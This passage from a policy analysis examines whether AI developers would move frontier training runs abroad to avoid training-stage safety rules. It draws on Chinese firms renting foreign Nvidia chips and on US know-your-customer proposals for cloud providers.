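Moving the data is easier than it sounds. Training compute in FLOP is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a trillion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 83 trillion tokens. At four bytes per token, that is around 330 terabytes of text. The finished weights would take up 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a full checkpoint, which includes everything needed to resume training, might take up 16 terabytes. Transfer time in seconds is eight times the number of bytes divided by the link's speed in bits per second.

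| What moves | Size | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 330 TB | 3 days | 7 hours |
| Images and video, if used | 10,000 TB | 93 days | 9 days |
| Full checkpoint | 16 TB | 3.6 hours | 21 minutes |
| Finished weights | 2 TB | 27 minutes | Under 3 minutes |

In practice, links run below their rated speed, so it is prudent to double these transfer times. A developer training on video would want a fast link, or could carry the data on hard drives, as some Chinese engineers did when they took data to Malaysia. The weights are the easiest thing to move, and a government trying to intercept a model being sent home would have minutes to do it.

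Networking within the site is more demanding. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the developer needs one connected cluster, and a campus with enough chips in total may not have a large enough cluster. Epoch's definition of a data center covers buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart that "may or may not be networked together". A site with 282,000 H100-equivalents may also have several tenants with separate networks.

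Staff costs are low because the operator provides the technicians and the developer's researchers can work remotely. DayOne says its center in Johor will train more than 1,000 operations engineers over time. Sending 50 of the developer's own people at an extra $200,000 each would cost $10 million, or 1% of the rent.

The security risk is harder to price. The weights spend three months in a data center that another company may run and the host government can enter. One way to estimate the cost is to multiply the added chance of theft by the value of being the only company with the model. If exclusivity is worth $5 billion, each additional percentage point of risk costs $50 million. A developer might accept this risk with a cloud company it already uses at home but not with an unfamiliar operator, which would favor Case A over Case B.

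Interruptions waste rent and delay the run. At a rent of $1 billion for 90 days, each lost day wastes about $11 million. If power cuts or failing equipment lower average utilization from 40% to 35%, the run takes 103 days on the same chips. Norwegian hydropower and a large contracted supply in Malaysia reduce the risk of power cuts, but a contract for enough energy over a year doesn't guarantee power in every hour.

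The Gulf also carries physical risk. In its summary of the war in Iran, Epoch expects that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data center construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it probably wouldn't derail the buildout as a whole. Data Center Map (*Stargate UAE*) withholds precise locations in some countries from the public because of the situation in the Middle East. Politics can delay a run in safer places too, through a host country's moratorium or, if the chips haven't arrived yet, a wait for a US export license.

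The largest of these costs may come from the contract's minimum length. A landlord with a waiting list has little reason to rent out 64,000 chips for only 90 days. If it insists on a full year, the bill rises from $1 billion to about $4 billion, and the developer needs other work for the chips during the remaining nine months, which most frontier developers would find. Taxes depend on the country and on how the parties structure the lease. A 5% tax that the developer can't recover would add $50 million to a $1 billion lease.

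### Training across several sites

A developer that can't find one site with 163,000 H100-equivalents might combine several. Training at CoreWeave's Norwegian site and the Melbourne site together would take 150 days. The difficulty is keeping the sites' copies of the model synchronized.

In the simplest method, each site holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data, and exchanges its proposed weight changes with the other sites after every step. If each step covers 60 million tokens, the example run has about 1.4 million steps, one every 5.6 seconds. Sending 2 terabytes in that time requires a link of nearly 3 terabits per second, about thirty times the faster link in the table above. If the sites exchange changes only every 100 steps, the average rate needed falls to about 29 gigabits per second, which a developer could plausibly rent. But the copies diverge between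 exchanges, and the finished model may be worse.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 essay, predicted progress on decentralized training because nearly every developer would benefit from it. Results from 2025 partly support that prediction. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes synchronized training across multiple data centers, so the method works for frontier models when one company runs all the sites. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut the necessary bandwidth about a hundredfold by exchanging updates less often and in pieces, but their models had only a few billion parameters. Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because many machines can generate attempts at a task and send back only the results. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 (2025), a model with 32 billion parameters,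 this way on volunteers' computers around the world. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus.

None of these is a frontier pretraining run split across data centers rented from unrelated companies in different countries. Splitting a run across two or three large, well-connected sites looks feasible for a company with Google's experience, but splitting it across fifty small ones does not, at least for a run this large. Using two or three sites somewhat widens the choice of countries, but it also means more contracts and more places where someone could steal the weights.

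The Hyperdimensional essay also warns that a developer could keep its use of each facility below a reporting threshold. Dividing the example run among six sites puts about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at each, below a threshold of 10²⁶. A duty on each data center may then not apply, though a duty on the developer based on the run's total compute still would.

### When a move pays

Let v be the value of having the model one day earlier, a the days of delay that the rule causes at home, m the days of delay that the move itself causes, and K the extra cost of training abroad. If the move succeeds in escaping the rule, it pays when

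v × (a − m) > K, or equivalently a > m + K/v

This example assumes that K is $300 million: a 20% premium on rent ($200 million), tax and legal costs ($50 million), links and security ($40 million) and staff ($10 million). The premium is a guess and may be too high, since Amazon's Capacity Blocks cost the same in every listed region. The example also assumes that the model would earn $10 billion a year in profit, and that profit lost to delay is never recovered. Each day of delay then costs about $27 million, so K/v is 11 days.

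The table gives the shortest delay at home that would justify a move.

| Value of a day | Chips ready abroad (m = 30) | Six-month wait (m = 180) | New site (m = 540) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 90 days | 240 days | 600 days |
| $27 million | 41 days | 191 days | 551 days |
| $100 million | 33 days | 183 days | 543 days |

The break-even point usually depends most on the wait for chips. If a day is worth $27 million to the developer, doubling the extra cost to $600 million adds only 11 days to the break-even point, while a six-month wait adds 150. Extra costs matter much more in two cases. A small developer for which a day is worth $1 million would need to avoid 300 days of delay to recover the $300 million extra cost. And if the landlord requires a year's lease and the developer has no use for the last nine months, the additional $3 billion adds 111 days even at $27 million a day.

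A notice requirement therefore gives almost nobody a reason to move, because the developer can file the notice while it prepares the run, so a is close to zero. A two-month wait for approval makes moving worthwhile for a developer with chips ready abroad, but not for one that has to queue for them. If approval takes a year, moving is worthwhile even with the queue. A refusal has no end date, so the developer would compare the cost of moving with the whole value of the model. In each case, a should include only the delay beyond the time the developer needs to prepare anyway. If approval takes 60 days and the developer spends 45 of them preparing its data, a is 15 days.

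The calculation so far assumes that the foreign run escapes the rule. If the chance of that is p, the break-even delay becomes (m + K/v)/p, because the developer incurs m and K whether or not the move works. A 50% chance that the statute covers the run anyway raises the break-even delay from 41 days to 82, before counting any penalty. Clear wording on foreign runs therefore deters moves even when the regulator has limited ability to detect them.

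Very few developers could have chips ready within 30 days during a shortage. The most likely are those that already have a foreign cluster, or whose cloud company has one and is willing to move other customers off it. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. So for the United States, the quickest moves would often be Case A, where the government also has authority over the cloud company.

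### Choosing a country for the next cluster

A developer that hasn't yet decided where to build has to wait for construction wherever it goes, so m is only the difference between building abroad and building at home. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) says that American projects are faster than those in most other countries but that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. If the local grid at home has no spare power, m could be negative.

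The extra cost of building abroad is also spread over many runs. A site for the example run would cost about $5.4 billion at the Melbourne site's cost per chip, and nearly the same at the typical $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power given in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Over four years, the site could host 16 runs of 90 days each. If building abroad costs 10% more, the extra cost is $34 million per run, little more than the cost of one day's delay. A rule that delayed every run by two weeks would cost the developer about $380 million per run, so over four years the delays would cost more than the site.

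That overstates the incentive, because not every run leads to a product worth $10 billion a year and a developer can learn to file its applications early. But a modest recurring delay could still determine which of two otherwise similar sites a developer chooses, even though it would never justify moving one run.

Building abroad to avoid a training-stage rule is risky for the developer because the home legislature can amend the rule to cover its own companies wherever they train, which would end the savings. Construction takes about a year and a half, and the chips then need several years of use to pay for themselves, so the legislature has time to act before the developer recovers its investment.

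## How Chinese developers trained abroad after chip sales to China were restricted

The best evidence that developers will train abroad to get around a rule comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded partly by renting the same chips in other countries. The restriction gave developers a strong reason to train elsewhere, although it isn't a training-stage rule, because it limits hardware and imposes no safety duty.

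For the United States these companies are Case C, and for China, their home country, they are Case B.

### Four suitcases

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer that the Wall Street Journal didn't name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. It planned to train a model there and bring it back to China. The newspaper's account, which Mint republished, relies mostly on people involved in the planning.

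The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China optimizing the data and adjusting the training program, because major changes would be hard once the data had left. They carried the drives by hand because they expected an internet transfer to take months. Transferring 80 terabytes takes about 18 hours at 10 gigabits per second and takes months only at around 100 megabits per second or less, so the company either had no fast link to Malaysia or preferred not to use one. On a trip in 2024 the engineers had packed all the drives in one piece of luggage, but this time they split them up to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

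The developer had first turned to this data center in July 2024, through a Singaporean subsidiary. Nvidia and its vendors then began auditing more strictly who was using their chips. Late that year, the data center asked the developer to work through a Malaysian entity instead, which the companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur. A corporate registry document lists three Malaysian citizens as its directors and an offshore holding company as its parent. The engineers eventually returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters.

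The Journal gave neither the type of chip nor the number in each server. Nvidia's training servers usually hold eight, which would make about 2,400 chips. If they were H100s running at 40% utilization, a 30-day month would yield

2,400 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a quarter of the EU's threshold and a fortieth of the one in California's SB 53. With A100s, an older chip about a third as fast, the total would be about 8 × 10²³. With H100s, the developer would still have needed four months to reach the EU's threshold and more than three years to reach SB 53's. The case shows that a fairly small company can train abroad with some inconvenience, but most compute-based safety rules would not have covered a run this size wherever it took place.

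### From 300 servers to whole campuses

By late 2025, much larger companies were renting computing power abroad. In November, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Asia Financial's *Nvidia's Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, the newspaper found that offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the United States moved to restrict sales of the H20, a scaled-down Nvidia chip that China had still been able to buy. TechSpot adds that "portions" of large training runs took place offshore, so the companies may have split the work between countries.

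The timing suggests that the chip restrictions caused much of the move. The one exception the Financial Times found, DeepSeek, also supports this, since it trained in China and had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the export bans. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a later report that DeepSeek was also using thousands of smuggled chips. Either way, it had chips in China and didn't have to rent them abroad. But the restrictions weren't the only cause. Techzine mentions that demand for training capacity was growing faster than China's infrastructure, and ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China, so it would want some foreign servers anyway.

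In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a cluster worth more than $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, a company founded in late 2023, would own and operate it. If a B200 has about the computing power of 2.5 H100s, as a B300 does, a training run on this cluster could pass SB 53's compute threshold in about a month. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani now has letters of intent that would raise its planned Malaysian capacity from about 80 megawatts to as much as 580 by 2027, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). A letter of intent is not a lease, and Aolani hasn't said how much of the added capacity would go to ByteDance.

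ByteDance has also rented chips in Europe. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, traces a deal for chips in Norway through documents that Nscale, a British cloud company, filed for its stock market listing. The customer, a Singaporean ByteDance subsidiary called Spring, supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. The filings never directly mentioned ByteDance.

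Tencent's largest reported deal was with the American company Oracle. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to pay about $7 billion to lease about 100,000 advanced chips in several Southeast Asian data centers for five years. That works out to $1.60 per chip-hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*, which also mentions an earlier Tencent deal, worth more than $1.2 billion, for chips in Japan and Australia. Tencent planned to use the Oracle chips first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan model, according to Exame's *Oracle cancela acordo de US$ 7 bilhões com Tencent* (2026). In early November Oracle reportedly cancelled the contract after US officials raised concerns.

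| Arrangement | Reported size | Evidence | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed developer in Malaysia | About 300 servers | People involved; a company register | Training |
| Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia | Not given | Unnamed people | Training |
| ByteDance through Aolani in Malaysia | About 36,000 chips, planned | Unnamed people; Nvidia and Aolani defended its legality on the record | Research and serving customers |
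| ByteDance through Nscale in Norway | Over 2,000 chips | Company filings | Not given |
| Tencent through Oracle | About 100,000 chips, cancelled | Unnamed people | Training, then running models |

All three reports of training in the table rely on unnamed sources. Asia Financial, TechSpot and Techzine retell the same Financial Times article, so they count as one source. Reuters could not immediately verify the Oracle lease (The Straits Times, *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle*, 2026) or its cancellation. The filings are stronger evidence, but they establish only rental, not training.

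ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes a technical analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese labs had used Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) for six leading models. The United States bans exports of these chips to China, so the labs must have rented or smuggled them, but the analysis doesn't show which.

### How much of China's computing is abroad

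Estimates of the share of China's AI compute that comes from rented foreign chips range from about a fifth to roughly 30%. ChinaTalk puts it at about a fifth in November 2026, and at a third of the compute that could train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, enough for seven simultaneous 90-day runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP each if none of the chips were serving customers. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch* quotes an analyst at Hutong Research who estimates roughly 30% of the total. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates about 1 million H100-equivalents out of 4.6 million, or 22%, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

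All of these figures are estimates. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative, and in April it had put the rented share at more than a third. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists remote access and smuggling as the two largest unknowns.

Satellite-based tracking gives limited evidence of where this capacity is. By ChinaTalk's count of Epoch AI's data, three sites in Johor, Malaysia, have about 94% of the tracked foreign capacity with links to Chinese tenants. One is the Nusajaya campus of DayOne, which gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes as having "a leading short-form video platform". ChinaTalk thinks this customer is probably ByteDance. If so, a Chinese company probably already occupies much of the best foreign site for a frontier run.

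Some of the clearest evidence that Chinese developers depended on these rentals appeared when the United States moved to end them. On November 12, 2026, Khaleej Times published a Reuters report, *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, that Chinese companies were trying to reserve foreign capacity before the rules tightened. The headline's "rush" may be too strong. The three unnamed sources described one large cloud provider discussing the idea internally, some companies contacting data centers, and smaller labs considering similar steps.

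After BIS issued its rule on November 16, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "it sets everyone back in China", and the company said that losing access could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data center expansion. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a person familiar with Moonshot, another Chinese developer, who said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign computing. Companies facing new restrictions have some reason to exaggerate the harm, but warning shareholders about delays hurts them too, and they would be unlikely to do it over a marginal source of chips.

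### Why renting was lawful when buying was restricted

The export controls mainly governed where companies could ship hardware. Nvidia could not send a B200 to China, but it usually needed no license to send one to Malaysia, and a Malaysian operator could then rent it to a customer in Beijing. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that ByteDance wasn't on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Nvidia said the rules allowed such clouds "by design". Nvidia profits from that reading, but the House of Representatives seems to have at least partly shared it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the Commerce Department authority over remote access to restricted chips, which it would have had little need to do if existing law clearly covered rentals.

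The legal position was less certain for anyone training a large model. The Biden administration proposed national caps on chip purchases in its final days, with security conditions for foreign buyers. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls under Biden, told the Wall Street Journal that the conditions could have barred Chinese users. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would scrap the caps, but it also issued guidance warning American companies to take steps to prevent customers from using US chips to train Chinese models. Several intermediaries usually stood between Nvidia and the Chinese user, so it was often unclear whether any of them had broken a rule or ignored the guidance.

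The restrictions never completely stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced chips. Goel reports in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* that the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 of them to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million. The approved chips were mostly a generation behind Blackwell. It isn't clear how many arrived, and Beijing held up some imports. The November 2026 rule finally addressed rentals by requiring a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies.

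### Would American or European developers do the same?

The Chinese companies' experience shows fairly well that moving training abroad is practical. Engineers can prepare a run at home, carry it out abroad and bring back the weights. Operators will sign leases with a newly registered subsidiary, and investors will pay for new buildings when they expect tenants. None of this is specific to China, so a safety regulator should assume that its own developers could do it too.

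Chinese developers had a stronger incentive to train abroad than American developers would have under most training-stage rules. In October 2026 a rack of B300s that sold for about $600,000 internationally reportedly fetched $2.8 million in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Training abroad could therefore be cheaper for a Chinese developer than training at home, and waiting at home had no end date. An American developer is in nearly the opposite position because most of the world's AI chips are in its own country. Only a refusal, a very long approval process or a ban on large runs would give it a comparable incentive to train abroad. DeepSeek's decision to train on the chips it had in China suggests that developers with enough chips at home tend to stay there.

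European developers fall somewhere between the two. Europe has few sites large enough for a frontier run, so a European company might train abroad to find chips and unintentionally escape a rule based on where training happens.

American developers who wanted to train abroad would find data centers willing to rent to them, perhaps more easily than before. After the November rule, Asian data centers that had expected Chinese tenants began offering their capacity to American buyers, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. An index of B300 rental prices fell 7% in about a month, to $7.19 an hour. The price was still well above the $4.55 of a year earlier, so there is no glut, but the freed capacity could shorten the wait for chips, which matters more than rent in deciding whether a move is worthwhile.

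The biggest difference is the role of the home government. The Chinese government did not stop its companies from training abroad, though it did push them toward Chinese chips. Regulators reportedly banned Nvidia chips from ByteDance's new data centers, and Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) mentions that Guangdong officials asked Tencent to support domestic suppliers. The US government wanted to prevent the offshore training but had no direct authority over the developers.

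A government enforcing a safety rule on its own developers would have the kind of access to them that Beijing has to Chinese developers. In the hard-drive case, the eight weeks of preparation took place in China, the engineers lived there, and the weights ended up there. A Malaysian company with Malaysian directors might satisfy a chip supplier's auditor, but it would offer much less protection from a home regulator that could question the engineers and demand the parent company's records. That regulator would still need a law covering training runs abroad and some reason to investigate.

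Washington can also influence American cloud companies more easily than this history might suggest. Oracle reportedly gave up a $7 billion contract about two weeks before BIS issued the rule, after officials expressed concern. An American developer in Case A would depend on a provider exposed to the same pressure. A European government would have less influence over an American provider and would lack Washington's control over the chips.

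The slow American response is a warning for safety regulators too. The chip controls began in October 2022, but BIS did not restrict rentals directly until November 2026, although Biden administration officials had worried about rentals throughout. Four years is enough time to build a data center and recover much of the cost of its chips. A developer considering a foreign site might therefore reasonably bet that its home legislature will be slow to close a gap in the rules, especially if companies that profit from it lobby to keep it open.

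## Identifying cloud customers: whom the duties reach and whom they miss

In the hard-drive case, the Malaysian data center knew its tenant was a Chinese developer, because it had asked that developer to rent through a Malaysian company. A know-your-customer (KYC) duty requires a provider like this to establish who its customer really is, keep a record and, in some schemes, tell the government. Banks have had such duties for decades. When a regulator can't question the developer, a KYC duty may be its only way to learn about a run.

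A duty to identify cloud customers affects offshore training differently depending on which providers and customers it covers. The most detailed American version, proposed in January 2024, would have produced reports on foreign developers but very few on American ones.

### How a KYC scheme works

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, adapted banks' know-your-customer duties for companies that rent out AI chips. Under their scheme, the provider would first collect the customer's proof of incorporation, list of directors, tax number and similar records. It would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25% of it. It would check this information against government registries and ask what the chips are for and whether anyone will sublet them. A company couldn't satisfy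 the scheme just by naming three local directors in Kuala Lumpur, because the provider would also have to record who owned or controlled the offshore holding company.

Next, the provider has to notice a large run. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into an upper limit on FLOP without seeing the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold, and a cutoff at 100% for any customer the provider still hasn't checked. On a big cluster these warnings come close together. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days would pass half of a 10²⁶ threshold after 9 days, 80% after 14 and the threshold itself after 18. Checking customers before signing the contract is safer, and it is practical because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to negotiate with a sales team anyway.

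A customer's total chip-hours overstate the size of its training run because they also include experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer's total compute could be two to four times what the training run uses, so a customer with a total of 10²⁶ FLOP may never have done a run above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask customers to declare what they are running and check the answers against signs such as the number of chips, how steadily they work and how much data leaves the cluster. They cite software that sorted jobs among ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, though mostly on jobs that researchers had run themselves. If 20 of 1,000 large jobs were reportable runs and the software were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would find 19 of the 20 but also raise 49 false alarms, which is accurate enough to justify calling a customer but not reporting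 one to the government.

The provider then keeps a record of what it has learned, including any decision to refuse a customer. These records would have helped in a case like Getty's, where the developer's own records were poor. Customers can disguise their names and addresses, but Heim and colleagues consider it very hard or impossible for them to alter the provider's billing data on which hardware they used and for how many hours.

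Egan and Heim would have cloud providers report only customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs include being on the Entity List, unexplained funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than current models need. A regulator enforcing a training-stage rule would want a simpler list of every customer above the threshold, to compare with the notices that developers have filed.

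Finally, the provider can refuse access to its chips. Heim and colleagues suggest that it could do so until the developer proves that it has notified the government of the run. A provider can also stop a run that has already started, which a chip seller cannot do after delivering the chips.

All this assumes the provider and the developer are different companies. Google trains on its own machines, and other leading developers have close financial ties to their cloud companies. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers with such ties have an incentive to collude on false reports, and suggest inspections and whistleblower protections.

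### The US proposal of January 2024

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. It was aimed at foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up. President Biden's Order 14110 of October 2023 added AI. It called for cloud companies to report foreign customers who train certain large models, and for foreign resellers to identify their customers too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) was the proposal to carry out both orders. Four definitions set its reach:

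- A **US IaaS provider** is a US person that offers infrastructure as a service, including a US reseller. A provider's foreign subsidiary doesn't count.
- A **US IaaS product** is one that a US person owns or that someone operates on US territory.
- A **foreign reseller** is a foreign person with an account at a US provider who supplies the service to others.
- A **foreign customer** is any customer that is not a US person.

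Providers would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from all customers, but would have had to verify the identities of only foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. They would have kept the records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Each provider could have designed its own checks, as long as it also specified what it would do when they failed, such as refusing to open the account. Foreign resellers would have needed a similar program. If evidence showed that a reseller had none, the US provider would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

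The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted cloud providers to report the training of large AI models that might help with cyberattacks and other malicious activity online, from finding software vulnerabilities to spreading disinformation. The Commerce Department would have translated this description into technical conditions, possibly including a compute threshold, which Order 14110 had set at 10²⁶ operations. "Training" meant any process in which a model learns from data using computing power, which would include reinforcement learning. The provider would have reported the customer's identifying details and the existence of the run. It would have broken the rule by failing to report a run that it knew or should have known about.

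This was a light training-stage rule that put the duty on the provider instead of the developer. The minimum report did not cover how the developer protected the weights, and Heim and colleagues found no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer's run because someone might misuse the model later.

Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. This removed the instruction on which the training report and the resellers' duties were based. Order 13984, which Trump had signed himself, stayed in force, so BIS could still finalize the general identity checks. The proposal does not bind anyone until a final version appears in Part 7 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

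### Why American customers were left out

Both parts of the proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. That power does not normally cover contracts between two American companies. The Act is also an awkward basis for permanent regulation, because the emergency would have to stay in force indefinitely. Heim and colleagues note that critics could call this government overreach.

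The table applies the proposal's definitions to six arrangements.

| Customer | Provider | Identity check and training report? |
|---|---|---|
| US developer | US company | No |
| US developer's foreign subsidiary | US company | Yes |
| Foreign developer, such as Tencent at Oracle | US company | Yes |
| Foreign developer | Foreign reseller of US capacity | Yes, through the reseller |
| Foreign developer, such as ByteDance at Aolani | Foreign company with its own chips | No |
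| US developer | Foreign company with its own chips | No |

As the first two rows show, CoreWeave would have reported an American developer that rented its Norwegian site through a Norwegian subsidiary, but not one that rented the site in its own name. This is odd because shell companies usually help customers hide.

Coverage also depends on the provider's corporate structure. If an American cloud company owns its Norwegian servers through a Norwegian subsidiary that also signs the contracts, the subsidiary isn't a US IaaS provider, and the servers may not be a US IaaS product. BIS could have argued that the subsidiary was a foreign reseller, but only if the capacity it sold belonged to the parent. BIS excluded foreign subsidiaries after commenters said that including them would exceed Order 13984. A legislature isn't bound by that order and could cover every provider that a domestic company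 controls.

### The September 2024 proposal for American developers

For domestic developers, Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from companies to assess the country's industrial base. BIS's September 2024 proposal would have required quarterly reports from US persons that were conducting a training run above 10²⁶ operations or planned to within six months. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters.

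That proposal did extend to runs abroad. Its definition of a covered US person included companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and the trigger for reporting a run didn't depend on where the computers were. An American company that rented chips in Norway or Malaysia would therefore have had to report the run, whoever operated the site. It might have avoided reporting by using a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate company organized under foreign law. The parent would then have had to report only if it was conducting the run itself, perhaps because its engineers in California were directing the work. Drafters can avoid disputes over which company is conducting the run by also covering runs conducted by any company the developer controls.

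This proposal wasn't final either when Trump revoked the order behind it.

Even if BIS had adopted both proposals, it would have had little to check American developers' reports of their own runs against, because cloud companies would have reported only the runs of foreign customers. Heim and colleagues want providers to identify large domestic customers as well, so that the government can compare the developer's report of a run with the provider's. They expect this to require new legislation, because the Defense Production Act doesn't create a continuing system for sharing and verifying information.

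### How many foreign sites have American operators

A US duty on operators applies to a foreign site only if an American company runs it. US-headquartered companies operated about 140 of the projects in the registry of foreign data center projects that Richardson and colleagues compiled, and those projects made up 48% of the $360 billion total investment.

Because 36% of the value had no identified operator, the true American share could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The researchers combine the lower figure with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil:

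0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

On this estimate, extending a duty from data centers in the United States to American operators everywhere would raise its coverage from 54% to 76% of world capacity. The remaining 24%, nearly 8 million H100-equivalents, would still be more than enough for a developer determined to train a model outside the duty's reach.

The 2024 proposal would have reached less than the registry suggests. Richardson and colleagues classify operators by headquarters, but the proposal excluded American companies' foreign subsidiaries. They also count companies that run a data center without renting out computing power. Equinix, which they list as American, mostly rents space and electricity to customers who bring their own servers. A developer that installs its own chips in such a building isn't buying infrastructure as a service, so a know-your-customer duty on cloud companies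 would miss it even domestically.

Coverage also varies by country. In 26 countries, all the investment with an identified operator was American-run. But more than $10 billion of projects in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had no identifiable American or Chinese operator.

Most other countries' cloud companies run few data centers abroad, so requiring them to identify their customers would reveal little about offshore training. France or Japan could still use know-your-customer (KYC) rules to learn who trains models on its territory, which would help a foreign regulator that has an agreement with it.

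### Objections and replies

*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the 2024 proposal's goal of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Commenters on an earlier notice had similarly argued that skilled hackers know how to get past identity checks.

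Cost is a serious objection to a scheme like this one, which covered every foreign account, even free trials. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. A scheme limited to frontier runs would be far cheaper. Even a $1 million investigation of one customer would add only 0.1% to a $1 billion lease. But the compute threshold has to keep rising. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the compute used for GPT-4 and expected training compute to double every six to twelve months. At that pace, it grows 8- to 64-fold in three years, so a threshold fixed in 2023 would by now cover many ordinary customers.

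Enforcement also costs money, but without enforcement a scheme may achieve very little. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

The privacy objection is weaker for frontier customers than for the public, because most frontier customers are large companies whose billing data the provider already has. Commercial secrecy is a bigger concern, since a competitor would pay well to know that a rival had started an unusually large run. Foreign governments may not trust the US government with that information, and European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report instead to the allied government where the customer is based, which would then share some of the information. This seems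 workable for Norway or Japan, but slower than direct reporting, and useless where the host government cares more about attracting business than collecting the information.

Cloud companies also fear losing customers to foreign competitors. Few honest developers would leave just to avoid a few days of paperwork, which is trivial next to the wait for chips. Customers with something to hide are the most likely to leave, and ByteDance's contracts with Aolani and Nscale show that large foreign operators will take Chinese tenants. The fear of lost business therefore seems exaggerated, but doubts about the duty's effectiveness are justified as long as only one country imposes it. Egan and Heim propose an international body modeled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fail to meet them. Agreement would be harder to reach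 for AI because some countries would gain from staying outside.

### Customers who divide their work

A developer could stay below a compute threshold by splitting a training run across several accounts or providers. Some bank customers in the United States do the same with cash, making several smaller transactions because banks must report those above $10,000, a practice known as structuring. If a developer opens several accounts with one provider, checks on beneficial owners should connect them. Splitting the run across providers is harder to detect, because none of them sees the whole run.

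Heim and colleagues think the scale of frontier training makes it difficult to stay below a compute threshold by splitting a run between cloud providers. If the threshold is slightly above the largest existing models and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips. The argument is weaker for smaller runs. A developer could split a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP between two providers and stay below 10²⁶ at each.

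It also matters whether the developer uses the providers at the same time or one after another. If it divides the example run equally among six providers, each provider's share stays below 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Method | Time at each provider | Average operations per second at each | What a provider could notice |
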